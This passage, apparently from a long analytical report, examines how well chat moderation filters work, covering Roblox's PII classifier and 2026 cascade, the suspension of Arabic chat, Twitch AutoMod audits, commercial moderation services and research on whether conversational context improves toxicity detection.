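Roblox has repeated the 98% figure without the test conditions. A footnote to its November 2025 post gave the false positive rate and the origin of the data, but its *Safety Snapshot*, published the same month, omits both. In June 2026, Mohamed El Sheakh, who manages Roblox's business in the Middle East, North Africa and Turkey, told an interviewer that the company's English technology "currently detects 98% of attempts" to share risky personal information, as quoted in PocketGamer.biz's *Roblox says “chat will remain off”* (2026). But the test counted snippets of chat, and a snippet can contain several attempts. Even if the figure did apply to attempts, and each had an independent 2% chance of getting through, someone who tried 35 times would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. People who learn from each blocked message should do better.

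Roblox has also reported that warnings and time-outs in text chat reduced filtered messages by 5%. This could mean that users broke the rules less often, or that they learned wordings the filter misses. Penalties from abuse reports fell by 6% in the same experiments. That favours the first explanation, because recipients can report messages that get past the filter.

The European reports contain more evidence about content that Roblox removed wrongly. In 2025, the company ruled on 374,241 complaints from EU users about removed content and fully or partly reversed its decision in 32% of them. Users choose which removals to appeal, so this percentage isn't a false positive rate. According to DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, independent experts in a 2019 review commissioned by Facebook asked Facebook to publish recall and precision and not to use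 appeal reversals as its only public measure of accuracy. Facebook replied that ambiguous cases would complicate such measures, although it already used them internally.

In a 2026 letter to Ofcom, the British communications regulator, Roblox wrote that its AI detects grooming patterns in text and voice messages. The public version of the letter omits technical details that "bad actors" could use to get around the controls. That risk gives companies a good reason to withhold live thresholds and blocked phrases, but a weaker reason to withhold overall recall (the share of harmful messages the filter catches), since that figure wouldn't help anyone reword a message. Recall for each language or type of harm would be more sensitive because abusers could use it to find where the filter is weakest.

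### The 2026 cascade

In March 2026, Roblox described a new third stage in its text filter. The first stage is a set of rules that staff can change within minutes when a news event makes a phrase a problem. The second is a set of specialised models that Roblox trained with the help of a larger one. They are fast, but Roblox says they reason poorly and miss terms whose meaning is changing. Very large models reason better, but they can't keep up with live chat and often produce more false positives. In the third stage, Roblox therefore sends them only the messages that the specialised models are uncertain about.

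Engineers call this arrangement a cascade. It reduces the trade-off between speed and quality because the larger model reads only a fraction of the chat. But a small model can give a harmful message a clearly low score. A single-message classifier gives "the blue one by the lake" a score under 0.1, so the message would pass without reaching the larger model.

This sets a limit on the recall of the whole system. Let a be the share of harmful messages that the small models block outright, u the share that they pass on as uncertain, and r the large model's recall on those. The recall of the cascade is then

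a + u × r.

Suppose the small models block 70% of harmful messages, pass 20% to a large model and wrongly score 10% as clearly safe. If the large model catches 90% of those it receives, the system blocks 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.90, or 88%. Even a perfect large model would raise the total only to 90%. To do better, Roblox would have to improve the small models, give them more context or widen the range of scores that counts as uncertain. A wider range would take much more computing at this scale. Sending 1% of 6.1 billion daily messages to the large model would mean processing about 700 a second.

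Roblox does not disclose the range of scores, the share of messages that falls within it, whether an uncertain message is held back until the large model has assessed it, or how many earlier messages that model receives. It says only that the large models are better at "assessing more context". Kaufman claimed more for the third layer in an April 2026 interview for The National's *Roblox expands child safety controls but Middle East chat remains off* (2026). The newspaper paraphrased him as saying that the layer uses large language models to assess "intent over time", including attempts to share personal information. If so, part of the filter now processes more than the few lines Kaufman had described eight months earlier. However, a newspaper's paraphrase is weak evidence for this, and it does not specify a length of time.

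The 20-fold cut in false negatives is also hard to reconcile with the 98% recall. If the old system missed 2% of violations, the new one would miss 0.1%, and its recall would be 99.9%. Yet El Sheakh still gave 98% in June 2026, three months after the announcement. If that figure applied to the cascade, the old system would have missed 40%. El Sheakh was most likely repeating the older test result for PII Classifier, while the 20-fold cut probably came from different data, perhaps chat with many more deliberate evasions. Roblox credits the cascade with better detection of words spelled with numbers and symbols, which would make a large difference on such data. Without the old system's false-negative rate, nobody outside the company can calculate how many requests for personal information still get through.

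### Why Arabic chat is still off

Roblox said in July 2025 that its users chat in 28 languages, although the headline of the same post gives 25. These counts do not show how well a filter works in each language. A February 2025 press release, published by Zawya as *Roblox launches in Arabic*, announced that text chat filtering was available in Arabic. Seven months later, the company suspended chat in Arabic-speaking countries across the Middle East after talks with regulators, who were worried about adults contacting children and the difficulty of moderating Arabic.

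Kaufman told The National in April 2026 that the problem is greatest in the third layer. Roblox wanted models developed for Arabic that understood both formal Arabic and the colloquial language children use. Arabic's many dialects add to the difficulty. Kaufman gave no date for restoring chat. In June, El Sheakh told PocketGamer.biz that chat would stay off in most of the region until Arabic moderation was closer to the maturity of the English models. *Roblox still lacks effective tools to moderate Arabic chat* (Al Shouk, 2026) reported on November 22 that the tools remained inadequate and chat was still disabled throughout the United Arab Emirates.

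In these interviews, Roblox compared its Arabic filter with its English one, which has 98% recall, but did not say what recall the Arabic filter has or would need to reach. A social gaming company loses a lot by turning off chat, so the decision is better evidence of a serious weakness than a statement would be. It does not show how large the weakness is, and regulators might have demanded the suspension even if the filter were better. It also does not show how well the filter works in the other languages where chat is still on. A 25% rise in detections across all supported languages could come almost entirely from English.

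### How Microsoft, Unity and Twitch describe their filters

Other companies document their filters mainly for developers who want to add them to a game or manage a channel. They explain the settings in detail but don't report what share of harmful messages the filters catch.

PlayFab Party, Microsoft's chat service for game developers, offers text moderation that normally replaces offensive words with asterisks. If the system classifies a message as offensive but can't identify specific terms, it masks the whole message, which suggests that it can assess whole messages as well as look for particular words. Messages are also fully masked when the moderation service fails, so the player who receives one can't tell why it was masked. Masking during an outage is cautious, because it hides harmless chat instead of letting harmful chat through.

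Microsoft claims support for more than 100 languages and detects the language of each message automatically. But developers can choose between family-friendly, medium and mature filtering only in English. The setting applies to each recipient, so two players may see different versions of the same message. A game can also offer players the unfiltered text. The instructions for developers don't mention using earlier messages as input.

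Unity sells a similar filter called Safe Text as part of its chat service Vivox. Unity's *Filter and censor messages with the adaptive chat filter* describes it as an AI-powered filter that "censors words in messages" according to the types of content a developer selects. The game has to specify the language of each message so that Safe Text can apply the right filter. If a player has set the game to English but types in Spanish, the message could go through the wrong filter. Unity does not say whether the AI processes the whole message, or any earlier ones, before censoring words.

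Twitch, a live-streaming platform, says its AutoMod tool holds a suspicious message until one of the channel's moderators approves or rejects it. Broadcasters choose a level from 0 (no filtering) to 4 for each of eight categories, including aggression, misogyny and swearing. In Twitch's own example, a preset overall level of 3 still leaves swearing unfiltered. None of the categories covers personal information, so "where do you live" would not obviously fit any of them.

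When AutoMod launched in 2016, Twitch said it used "machine learning and natural language processing", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Twitch's new AutoMod tool uses "machine learning" to create less toxic chat*. Broadcasters can also add their own blocked terms, which are matched much more simply. A term of several words blocks any message that contains all of them, in any order, so banning "hi there" also blocks "there hi". Banning "where do you live" would also block "do you know where the devs live", a question about the game's makers.

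Developers can check in advance whether AutoMod would hold a message by submitting its text and the channel whose settings apply. They don't submit the sender or any earlier messages, so the check can't show how AutoMod would respond to a message that is harmful only as a reply. If live AutoMod receives the same inputs, it would have no basis for holding such a reply for human moderators, who have the context to recognise it.

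## Laboratory tests of conversational context and larger models

The most direct way to learn whether earlier messages help a filter is to run the same model on human-labelled text with and without those messages. Researchers have tried this on Wikipedia discussions, news comments and game chat, and their results seem to conflict. Some found that context made no difference to a classifier, while others found that most toxic messages are toxic only because of what came before them.

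### The early doubt about context

In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) first tested whether context changes how people judge comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. One group of crowd workers judged 250 comments without context. A second group also saw the title of the discussion and the comment that each one answered, known as its parent. The label changed for 13 comments, or 5.2%. Workers judged nine of these toxic only when they saw the context, and the other four toxic only when they didn't.

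The researchers then trained several classifiers on a larger set and tested them on comments that annotators had read in context. They measured the AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 50%. BERT reached 73.5% whether or not its input included the parent comment. The AUC of Perspective, Google's service for scoring toxicity, rose from 79.3% to 81.9% when the researchers added the parent comment, but the difference was not statistically significant.

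Context-sensitive comments are rare overall but common among toxic comments. Annotators called 16 of the 250 comments toxic in context, and nine of those, or 56%, were toxic only in context. In the larger set, annotators called 1.5% of comments toxic when they saw the parent and 0.6% of a similar group when they did not, which suggests that at least 60% of the toxic comments depended on the parent. These estimates are rough, because only three people per group judged each comment and any new group would have labelled some comments differently. Pavlopoulos and colleagues suggested that context-sensitive comments are too rare for a classifier to learn from, but the experiment's main problem was a shortage of toxic comments of any kind. The training sets drawn from this collection contained about 90 at most, and each test set about 30, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit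 from context.

*Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations*, published in 2021, reviewed earlier studies and also concluded that context changed people's judgments, but that models given the context performed no better or even worse.

A follow-up study partly explained the puzzle. In *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021) took 10,000 news-site comments that annotators had judged without context, and asked new annotators to judge them with the parent comment in view. The toxic or non-toxic label stayed the same for 94.7%. Giving Perspective the parent comment had no visible effect across all 10,000, but it clearly reduced errors on comments where the share of annotators who saw toxicity had shifted by at least 20 percentage points. The many comments that needed no context had hidden this benefit in the average.

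Perspective made larger errors on context-sensitive comments than on others, even when it was given the parent comment. Xenos and colleagues think this is because the people who labeled its training data had not seen the parent comments.

In this study, context usually made comments look less toxic. "Keep the hell out" sounds hostile until one learns that somebody had asked about a film with "hell out" in its title. The researchers describe this as consistent with their 2020 results, but in 2020 context made more comments seem toxic than it made seem harmless. A filter that uses context mainly avoids false alarms if context makes messages look less toxic, and mainly avoids misses if it makes them look more toxic. Results from one kind of text may therefore be a poor guide to which error context would reduce in a chat filter.

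### What earlier lines added to ToxBuster

ToxBuster, the Ubisoft model that reads earlier chat and tags words in the current line, gave the first clear sign that the early doubt might not apply to games. Its developers had more toxic text because they chose busy matches and matches in which someone had reported a player. Yang, Maricar and colleagues (2023) explain in *ToxBuster*, an earlier account of the same project, that three annotators judged each line with all the earlier lines of the match in view, so that the labels reflected the conversation.

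Yang and colleagues then removed parts of the input to see what each contributed. The table shows the results for Rainbow Six Siege, averaged over five random splits of the data.

| What the model received | F1 score |
|---|---|
| The current line only | 77.4% |
| Also the sender's own earlier lines | 78.9% |
| Also other players' earlier lines that the sender could see | 81.7% |
| Also which player wrote each line | 82.4% |
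| Also each writer's team, and whether the line was for the team or everyone | 83.3% |

The sender's own lines added 1.5 points, about as much as the score varied between splits. Other players' lines added nearly three more. That fits the example of Ben and his house by the lake, where Ana's question makes his answer dangerous.

Longer inputs also helped. Yang and colleagues report an F1 score of 77.1% with 64 tokens, no better than with the current line alone. The score rose to 78.9% with 128 tokens, 81.4% with 256 and 82.1% with 512. The last doubling added less than a point, so most of the benefit came from the recent part of the match. Roblox had set up its early chat models for 64 tokens. If its chat resembled Ubisoft's, filling the rest of that input with earlier lines would have helped little.

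These F1 scores are averages over nine categories, weighted by how common each one is. The most common category, harmless chat, makes up 68% of the lines, so a filter that flagged nothing would have an average recall of 68%, compared with ToxBuster's 83.6%. The recall and number of lines for each category imply that the model gave the correct label to only about 61% of the toxic lines, though it flagged some of the others under the wrong label. Yang and colleagues did not break down the benefit of chat history by category, so their results don't show whether earlier lines helped with threats, where recall was 23%, or with the endangerment of minors, where it was 29%.

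The weighting also makes it harder to compare ToxBuster with other products. Yang and colleagues report recall of 24% for Perspective and 29% for CleanSpeak, a commercial filter based on keywords and patterns. Those figures must cover only toxic lines, since an average that included harmless chat would be far higher. ToxBuster's average recall was already 77.9% without chat history, so most of whatever lead it had came from training on game chat.

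The developers also compared the model's decisions with a week of reports from players. They set the threshold so that 90% of flags were correct on the labelled data. At that setting, ToxBuster flagged 82.1% of the players whom others had reported for their chat. High recall is easier to reach when counting players instead of messages, because a player who writes a lot has many chances to be flagged. The same setting flagged 29.5% of all players. Only 5.5% of players had been reported for their chat, so about 85% of the players the model flagged had not been reported.

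Some of those unreported players were surely toxic, because many people never file reports and the game let them give only one reason when they did. But at this threshold the model missed most of the serious abuse. It caught 67% of spam, a category that includes typing nonsense and repeating words, and no more than 14% of any other category. A platform could use such a model to choose which players' chat its moderators should read first, but as a live filter at the same threshold it would let through more than 99% of threats.

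### Messages that are toxic only in context

The strongest claim for context comes from the study of Dota 2 and Call of Duty chat described earlier. Schurger-Foy and colleagues found that 67% of toxic messages across the two games were toxic only because of earlier messages. Much of the dispute about how often context matters comes from dividing by different totals. The 5.2% figure from Wikipedia is a share of all comments, whereas the 67% is a share of toxic messages. As a share of toxic comments, the Wikipedia figure is 56%, close to the 50% in Dota 2.

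The sampling and the definition of toxicity may help explain the 89% in Call of Duty. The sample included only matches with at least ten messages, in which every player had written at least three. Context also mattered more because taunting counted as toxic only if a player kept repeating it, which can't be detected from a single message.

Activision, the game's publisher, also filters the chat as people type, while the Dota 2 messages were unfiltered. Schurger-Foy and colleagues suggest that Call of Duty players may have learned to write abuse that a filter cannot recognise. A simpler possibility is that blocked messages are missing from the data, so the filter has already removed much of the abuse that is toxic by itself. If the split was originally even, as in Dota 2, a filter that removed seven out of eight messages that were toxic by themselves and none of the context-dependent ones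 would leave a sample in which 89% depended on context. The Call of Duty figure would then measure what gets past the filter rather than what players write.

A classifier may not be able to use the context that people need. The researchers trained a small transformer on 100 labelled matches per game and measured its balanced accuracy, the average of its recall on toxic messages and its recall on harmless ones, for which guessing gives 50%. On Dota 2, the basic model reached 71% when it read the sender's earlier messages and only 65% when it read everyone's. The ToxBuster result was the reverse, probably because ToxBuster learned from about 57,000 lines of Rainbow Six Siege chat and the Dota 2 model from about 3,000. With so few examples, the Dota 2 model probably could not learn how one player's words change the meaning of another's.

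Pretraining helped make up for the shortage. The researchers first had the model predict hidden words in millions of unlabelled game messages, with markers showing who had written each one. Its balanced accuracy on Dota 2 rose to 77% with the sender's messages as context and 75% with everyone's. On Call of Duty it improved by two points at most, perhaps because players there also talked by voice. The better Dota 2 model caught 71% of toxic messages, but only 17% of the messages it flagged were toxic. Schurger-Foy, Kocielnik and colleagues later named the method C-DAP in *Context-Aware Toxicity Detection in Game Chat* (2026) and reported that it consistently beat strong alternatives with about 100 labelled matches.

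The 2025 results compare two kinds of conversation history with each other, but do not compare either with the message alone. They therefore give better support to the claim that people often needed earlier messages to recognise abuse than to a claim about the model.

Another experiment used no text from the current match. The researchers averaged their model's predictions over everything each Call of Duty player had written in other matches that week, then labelled all of that player's messages according to the average. This reached 74% balanced accuracy, compared with 75% for the best model that used the messages themselves. The experiment covered only players who had written at least 50 messages that week. A platform that acted directly on these labels would block harmless remarks from anyone with a bad record. Adding a player's past matches to the classifier's input did not improve its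 results.

### Why the results differ

The table sets out the tests that bear on whether earlier messages improve a classifier. A point is a percentage point of F1 score.

| Study | Text | Did annotators see earlier messages? | Effect of context on the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues | Wikipedia comments | Yes for all test data and half the training data | None detected |
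| Xenos and colleagues | News comments | Yes for the test data, no for the training data | Fewer errors, but only on context-sensitive comments |
| Yang and colleagues | Rainbow Six Siege chat | Yes | Gain of 5.9 points |
| Yang and colleagues | For Honor chat | Yes | Gain of 3.2 points |
| Yang and colleagues | Dota 2 chat | Yes | Gain of 0.5 points, not significant |
| Yang and colleagues | News comments | No | Gain of 1.0 point, not significant |
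| Schurger-Foy and colleagues | Dota 2 and Call of Duty chat | Yes | Other players' messages lowered accuracy; no test without history |

How much context helps probably depends a great deal on the kind of text. The news comments averaged 55 words and could often be judged on their own, and each had only about one earlier comment for context. Lines of Rainbow Six Siege chat averaged about three words and could have dozens of lines before them. Context has also helped outside game chat. *Context Matters* (2025) tested four classifiers on replies to tweets and found that they improved substantially when they could also use the tweet being answered.

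Yang and colleagues' Dota 2 result shows how labels can hide the benefit of chat history. They adapted an existing dataset in which annotators had judged several consecutive lines from one player as a group. When annotators had labeled a group explicitly toxic, the researchers split it into lines and marked only those containing a toxic word as toxic. About 70% of the toxic lines got their labels this way. A classifier can reproduce those labels by looking only for toxic words, so chat history could add little.

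Labels made without context can also penalize a classifier for using the conversation correctly, because its answers will sometimes disagree with them. The position paper *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) argues that context is part of what toxicity is. If so, an annotator who sees only "great argument!" is judging something different from an annotator who sees the whole conversation.

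The size of any gain depends on how the data were sampled. Toxic lines made up a third of the Rainbow Six Siege data and 1.5% of the Wikipedia comments that annotators read in context. The larger share in the game data gave ToxBuster thousands of examples to learn from and made improvements easier to detect. It also means the 5.9-point gain applies to unusually hostile matches and could be smaller in ordinary ones.

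No study varied these conditions one at a time, so their separate effects remain unknown. But in most tests where context did not help, the data included little conversation history or few toxic examples, or the labels did not depend on the conversation. These results are therefore not a good reason for a platform to judge each chat message alone.

### Small trained models and large general ones

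Giving a filter earlier messages is one way to improve it, and using a larger model is another. Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen compared several sizes and types of model on single messages from Dota 2. The table includes DistilBERT, the compact model that Roblox had adopted by 2020, and DialoGPT, a larger model that Microsoft built to hold conversations. It also includes a support vector machine, an older and much simpler classifier, which received one vector summarising each message.

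| Model | Training for the task | F1 score | Time per message | Cost per million messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 2,613 Dota 2 messages | 93.6% | 100 ms | $5 |
| GPT-4 | None | 86.6% | 1,100 ms | About $1,400 |
| Support vector machine | Wikipedia comments | 74.1% | 35 ms | $0.50 |
| GPT-3.5 | None | 72.0% | 713 ms | $1,400 |
| DialoGPT | 2,613 Dota 2 messages | 58.6% | 156 ms | $5 |

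In this test, DistilBERT was more accurate than GPT-4, eleven times as fast and far cheaper. But it had the advantage of training on messages from the same collection as the test messages, while GPT-4 had only a short instruction to classify the message as toxic or clean. A platform with its own labelled chat could give a small model the same advantage, so the comparison is useful, but it does not show that small models are better at the task in general. Both OpenAI models are also several generations old.

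The difference in accuracy is less certain than it appears in the table. To save money, the researchers tested the OpenAI models on just 100 messages, 32 of them toxic. GPT-4 caught 29 of those, or 91%, but with so few examples its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 97%, a range that includes DistilBERT's 92%. DistilBERT's test set also had a larger share of toxic messages, about 45% judging by its reported scores, which raises precision. If that share had been 32%, as in GPT-4's sample, DistilBERT's precision would have been about 92% instead of 95%, still higher than GPT-4's 83%. DistilBERT therefore probably raised fewer false alarms, but the test does not show that it missed less abuse.

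The results did not depend on model size alone. DialoGPT has five times as many parameters as DistilBERT and was trained on the same number of messages, but it caught only 51% of the toxic ones. Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen attribute this partly to DialoGPT being designed for conversation instead of classification. They also trained it differently, adjusting less than half a percent of its parameters.

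Even large errors in the estimates would not close the gap in cost. At the 6.1 billion messages a day that Roblox reported in 2025, DistilBERT would cost about $30,000 a day and GPT-4 about $8.5 million, based on the figures in the table. Costs like these help explain the cascade that Roblox announced in March 2026. A larger model might justify its cost by following a long conversation better than a small one can, but this experiment could not test that because every model received one message at a time.

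### Guard models outside their usual setting

Guard models are candidates for moderating chat because they label text as safe or unsafe, and many accept whole conversations. However, their developers usually designed them for conversations between people and AI. *AprielGuard* (2025) describes Meta's Llama Guard as a family of models for such conversations, and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard as a family for assessing users' prompts and models' responses. Asking a chatbot where it lives endangers nobody, so training on these conversations is unlikely to teach a guard model that the same question can be dangerous when a stranger asks a child.

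The usual tests reflect the same purpose. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) evaluates how well guards identify harmful requests, harmful model replies and replies that refuse a request. Roblox (2025) tested its own guard for language models on 2,873 pairs of prompts and responses that contained no text from its users. A high score on such a test is little evidence of how well the guard would work on players' chat.

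Guard models also differ greatly from one another. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), which studies risk that builds up over a conversation with a language model, tested two of them on a set of human-written texts. Qwen3Guard had an AUC of 99.7%, and a small version of Llama Guard 3 had 69.5%. One guard's failure on a kind of text is therefore weak evidence that others will fail on it.

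### One classifier, two very different scores

Roblox has compared its own PII Classifier with guard models on chat between people. The table gives F1 scores from the company's 2025 and later comparisons. The later tests include a refreshed internal set and a public chat benchmark. Piiranha and OpenAI's Privacy Filter both tag personal details in text.

| Model | Input in the later tests | English set, 2025 | Refreshed internal set | Public chat benchmark |
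|---|---|---|---|---|
| PII Classifier v2 | Conversation | Not tested | 90.5% | 88.8% |
| PII Classifier v1 | Target user's text | 94.3% (version 1.1) | 63.4% | 64.7% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Conversation where possible | Not tested | 15.6% | 66.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | Conversation where possible | 26.6% | 21.9% | 54.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Conversation where possible | 27.7% | 12.9% | 56.2% |
| Privacy Filter | Target user's text | Not tested | 21.0% | 58.2% |
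| Piiranha | Target user's text | 13.9% | 21.0% | 58.3% |

Version 2 leads by 27 points on the refreshed internal set, but it received everyone's messages, while version 1 and the taggers received only those of the user under evaluation. Version 2 also had training data in 189 languages instead of 17, and new examples from automated attempts to fool it. The lead could come from any of these changes. Roblox says that version 2 still beats version 1 when both receive only the target user's text, but it gives no score for that test. That score would show how much of the improvement comes from including the rest of the conversation, as the step-by-step comparison did for ToxBuster.

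The guard models received the conversation where possible, so a lack of context does not explain their low scores. A bigger reason is probably that the tools were built for different tasks. A guard's general policy may not forbid asking for personal information, and taggers miss requests that contain no personal information themselves.

The taggers' scores suggest that they were of almost no use on the internal set. Privacy Filter and Piiranha have exactly the same score there, 20.98%. This could be a copying error. But it is also what would happen if neither model could tell violations from other chat. The table reports each model's best F1 score, and the best threshold for a useless classifier is one that flags everything. Recall is then 100% and precision equals p, the share of examples that are violations, which makes the F1 score

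2p / (1 + p).

That comes to 20.98% if p is 11.7%, a plausible share for such a test set. If this explanation is right, both taggers did no better than a filter that hides every message.

Changing the test moved the score more than replacing version 1 with version 2 did. In November 2025, Roblox reported 94.3% for version 1.1 on more than 47,000 examples of English chat. On the refreshed set, version 1 scores 63.4%. Roblox does not specify whether this is version 1.1, but a minor update is unlikely to explain a gap of 31 points. Language may explain some of it, because Roblox reports 83.1% for version 1.1 on chat in all languages. The new set may also contain more deliberate evasions, or more violations that are recognisable only from other people's messages.

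Other models' scores also changed, with Llama Guard 3 8B falling from 27.7% to 12.9% and Piiranha rising from 13.9% to 21.0%. The order of the models depends on the test. Qwen3Guard is far behind version 1 on the refreshed internal set but slightly ahead of it on the public benchmark, where Qwen3Guard had the advantage of conversational context.

The public benchmark lets outsiders repeat the comparison, but ROOST describes its conversations as synthetic and built around evasion techniques. Roblox also used synthetic chat and simulated evasions to train its classifiers, so the benchmark may resemble their training data. In 2025, the company tested version 1.1 on an outside public dataset that labels personal details in text but not requests for them. Version 1.1 scored 45.5%, higher than every rival Roblox tested but less than half its score on the company's own English chat.

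Roblox's choice of thresholds adds a smaller bias. For models that output a score, Roblox used the threshold that gave the best F1 on the test set itself. Most guard models output only a yes or no, so Roblox could not tune them this way. With tens of thousands of examples, tuning one threshold should inflate the result only slightly. The larger risk is that a threshold chosen on one dataset works badly on another, since a live filter has to use one chosen in advance.

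F1, like precision, depends on how common violations are. At the 98% recall and 1% false positive rate that Roblox reported for its English test, F1 is 94% if 9.3% of the examples are violations, but only 16% if 0.1% are.

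## Prepared messages sent to live filters

Outsiders can't reproduce a platform's live filter in a laboratory because they can't copy its blocklists, thresholds and settings. Researchers can test the live filter by sending it messages already labelled as, for example, hateful or harmless, and recording which get through. Because they know every message they sent, they can calculate a false negative rate. Someone who only records public chat can't, since the filter has already hidden part of the text. But the rate applies only to the messages the researchers chose, which may be easier or harder to recognise than those users write.

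### The audit of Twitch's AutoMod

Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, surveyed 43 large platforms and chose Twitch because they could run channels there without an audience, so nobody else would see the hateful messages they sent. Twitch's filter, AutoMod, also reports which part of a message triggered it, and under which category.

Each test used three automated accounts. One sent messages, another recorded what an ordinary viewer would see, and the third received a notice whenever AutoMod held a message back. Between December 2024 and January 2025, the researchers sent about 300,000 messages from a pool of more than 107,000 comments. Some messages reached neither of the other two accounts. Most of these contained particular slurs, so the researchers inferred that Twitch has a separate blocklist that acts before AutoMod. Their recall figures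 count these messages as blocked.

AutoMod has separate filters for four kinds of content: misogyny; hate based on disability; hate based on race, ethnicity or religion; and hate based on sexuality or gender. For the main test, the researchers set all four filters to the maximum level.

| Test set | Content | Hateful messages missed | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBIC | Social media posts | 81% | 9% |
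| DynaHate | Sentences that people wrote to fool hate speech classifiers | 59% | 41% |
| ToxiGen | Statements generated by GPT-3, mostly without slurs | 93% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | Tweets that express hate indirectly | 94% | 3% |
| All four | | 78% | 16% |

AutoMod's recall was highest on DynaHate, where it caught 41% of the hateful messages. But it also blocked 41% of the harmless ones, so it did no better than a filter that blocks messages at random. The overall recall of 22% depends heavily on DynaHate, which, judging by the sizes of the test sets, supplied about two fifths of the hateful messages and three quarters of those that AutoMod caught.

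The SBIC result is more informative because real people wrote the posts for other readers. Shukla and colleagues counted a post as hateful only if every annotator had found it offensive, so few of the misses should be borderline cases. However, an offensive post may be rude without attacking a group, and these four filters aren't meant to catch general rudeness. When the researchers also tested each filter on SBIC posts about the groups it is supposed to protect, recall was still only 17% to 32%.

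### The same messages with and without slurs

To find out what AutoMod responds to, the researchers took 110 SBIC posts that it had missed and checked that they were offensive but contained no slurs. They then replaced the name of each group with a slur for that group and sent the posts again. Twitch blocked all 110, correctly, because it forbids hateful slurs. But a filter that detected hateful meaning would also have caught many of the originals, which made the same attacks without slurs.

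Another test put sensitive words in harmless sentences. Twitch's guidelines allow some otherwise forbidden terms when the speaker clearly means them in an empowering or affectionate way. The researchers picked 20 sensitive phrases that were not slurs and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write educational, friendly or neutral sentences around them. One sentence called for education about the dangers of a terrorist group, and another told someone that they were family whether or not they were gay. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at its middle level and 98.5% at its maximum.

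These percentages fit a set of 200 sentences, ten per phrase, of which 21 got through at the middle level. AutoMod may have recognised those 21 as harmless, or two of the phrases may not have triggered it at that level, which would account for 20 of them. A breakdown by phrase would show which explanation is right, but the researchers did not publish one.

Small changes in spelling often got sensitive terms past AutoMod. It blocked all 50 sentences containing the terms in their normal spelling. After GPT-4o altered the terms, AutoMod blocked 42% of the sentences with misspellings that sounded the same, 22% of those with inserted spaces, 20% of those with inserted punctuation and 4% of those with asterisks in place of letters. It blocked none of the terms spelled backwards. AutoMod recognised a few notorious slurs in every form except backwards, so Twitch may have prepared for variants of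 those words in particular.

On these tests, AutoMod behaves much like a word list, although Twitch says it uses machine learning. The results could come from an actual word list or from a classifier that learned to treat slurs as the main sign of hate. The blocklist that acts before AutoMod adds to the uncertainty, because the researchers don't report how many of the 110 posts with slurs it stopped.

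Blocklists can also protect some groups better than others. With the filter for race, ethnicity and religion switched off, the blocklist accounted for 37.4% of the recall on hate against Black people in two of the test sets, compared with 6.1% for Jewish people and 8.6% for Muslims.

### Five commercial services

Many websites use a large technology company's moderation service instead of building their own. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five such services between March and August 2024. They used texts from SBIC, part of ToxiGen, HateXplain (short posts) and Civil Comments (longer comments). In each table cell, the first figure is the percentage of hateful texts the service missed, and the second is the percentage of harmless texts it flagged.

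| Service | ToxiGen | SBIC | HateXplain | Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 52 / 7 | 25 / 13 | 20 / 44 | 8 / 8 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 54 / 6 | 53 / 9 | 9 / 41 | 26 / 17 |
| Perspective | 75 / 1 | 55 / 22 | 21 / 42 | 21 / 3 |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 64 / 16 | 42 / 32 | 10 / 61 | 28 / 20 |
| Google Natural Language | 36 / 39 | 22 / 50 | 4 / 77 | 2 / 58 |

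One figure in the table, OpenAI's miss rate on ToxiGen, is a correction. Hartmann and colleagues give it as 33.2%, but they also report 70.3% accuracy on a balanced set and a 5.6% false positive rate, which together imply a miss rate of about 54%.

The choice of test set can matter more than the choice of service. Amazon's service missed 8% of the hateful texts in Civil Comments and 52% in ToxiGen, though it wrongly flagged about the same share of harmless texts in both. Perspective had an AUC of 97% on Civil Comments, which its developer, the Google company Jigsaw, had published, and between 70% and 83% on the other three sets. Jigsaw reports 97% to 99% from its own tests.

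AutoMod compares poorly with these services on the two test sets that both audits used. OpenAI's service and AutoMod each wrongly flagged 9% of harmless SBIC posts, but OpenAI's service caught 47% of the hateful ones, while AutoMod caught 19%. On ToxiGen, Perspective caught more hate than AutoMod with slightly fewer false alarms. The comparison is approximate because the two teams selected and labelled their samples differently.

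### Which groups the services fail

For each of eight groups, Hartmann and colleagues calculated the AUC on a set of texts, half of which were about that group. On ToxiGen, OpenAI's service scored between 82% and 93% for every group. Google's scored 41% for disabled people and 49% for Jewish people, and Microsoft's scored 49% for LGBTQIA+ people, all below the 50% expected from guessing.

Google blocked too much. It flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so it must have flagged at least 185 harmless statements. The researchers found that the services mainly overblocked texts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people, and were more likely to miss hate against disabled, Asian and Latin American people.

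If a service relies on a group's name, the group can suffer from both errors, because harmless sentences that contain the name score too high and hateful sentences that avoid it score too low. To test for this, the researchers compared sentences that differed only in the name of the group, such as "Being gay is great" and "Being straight is great". They used about 25,700 artificial pairs and 9,200 from HateXplain. The word "gay" raised the score by 0.24 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, which could push a harmless sentence from 0.3 to 0.54, past a threshold of 0.5. The effect was smaller for most other groups, and OpenAI's service showed the least bias overall.

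The training data probably explain much of this. In HateXplain, 85% of the sentences containing one of these neutral group names were labelled as hate speech, as were 97% of those with names referring to Muslims. A classifier trained on such sentences can learn to rely on the name, just as it can on a slur. Hartmann and colleagues also hid words and compared the scores to estimate how much each word contributed to the services' mistakes. Group names often pushed harmless texts over the threshold, and pleasant words such as "lucky", "brave" and "health" pulled hateful texts below it.

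Google's service used PaLM 2, a large language model, and Perspective used models based on a multilingual version of BERT, so these systems are not simple word lists. A company can therefore accurately describe its model as contextual even if many of its results depend on a single word.

### Whether the results apply to ordinary chat

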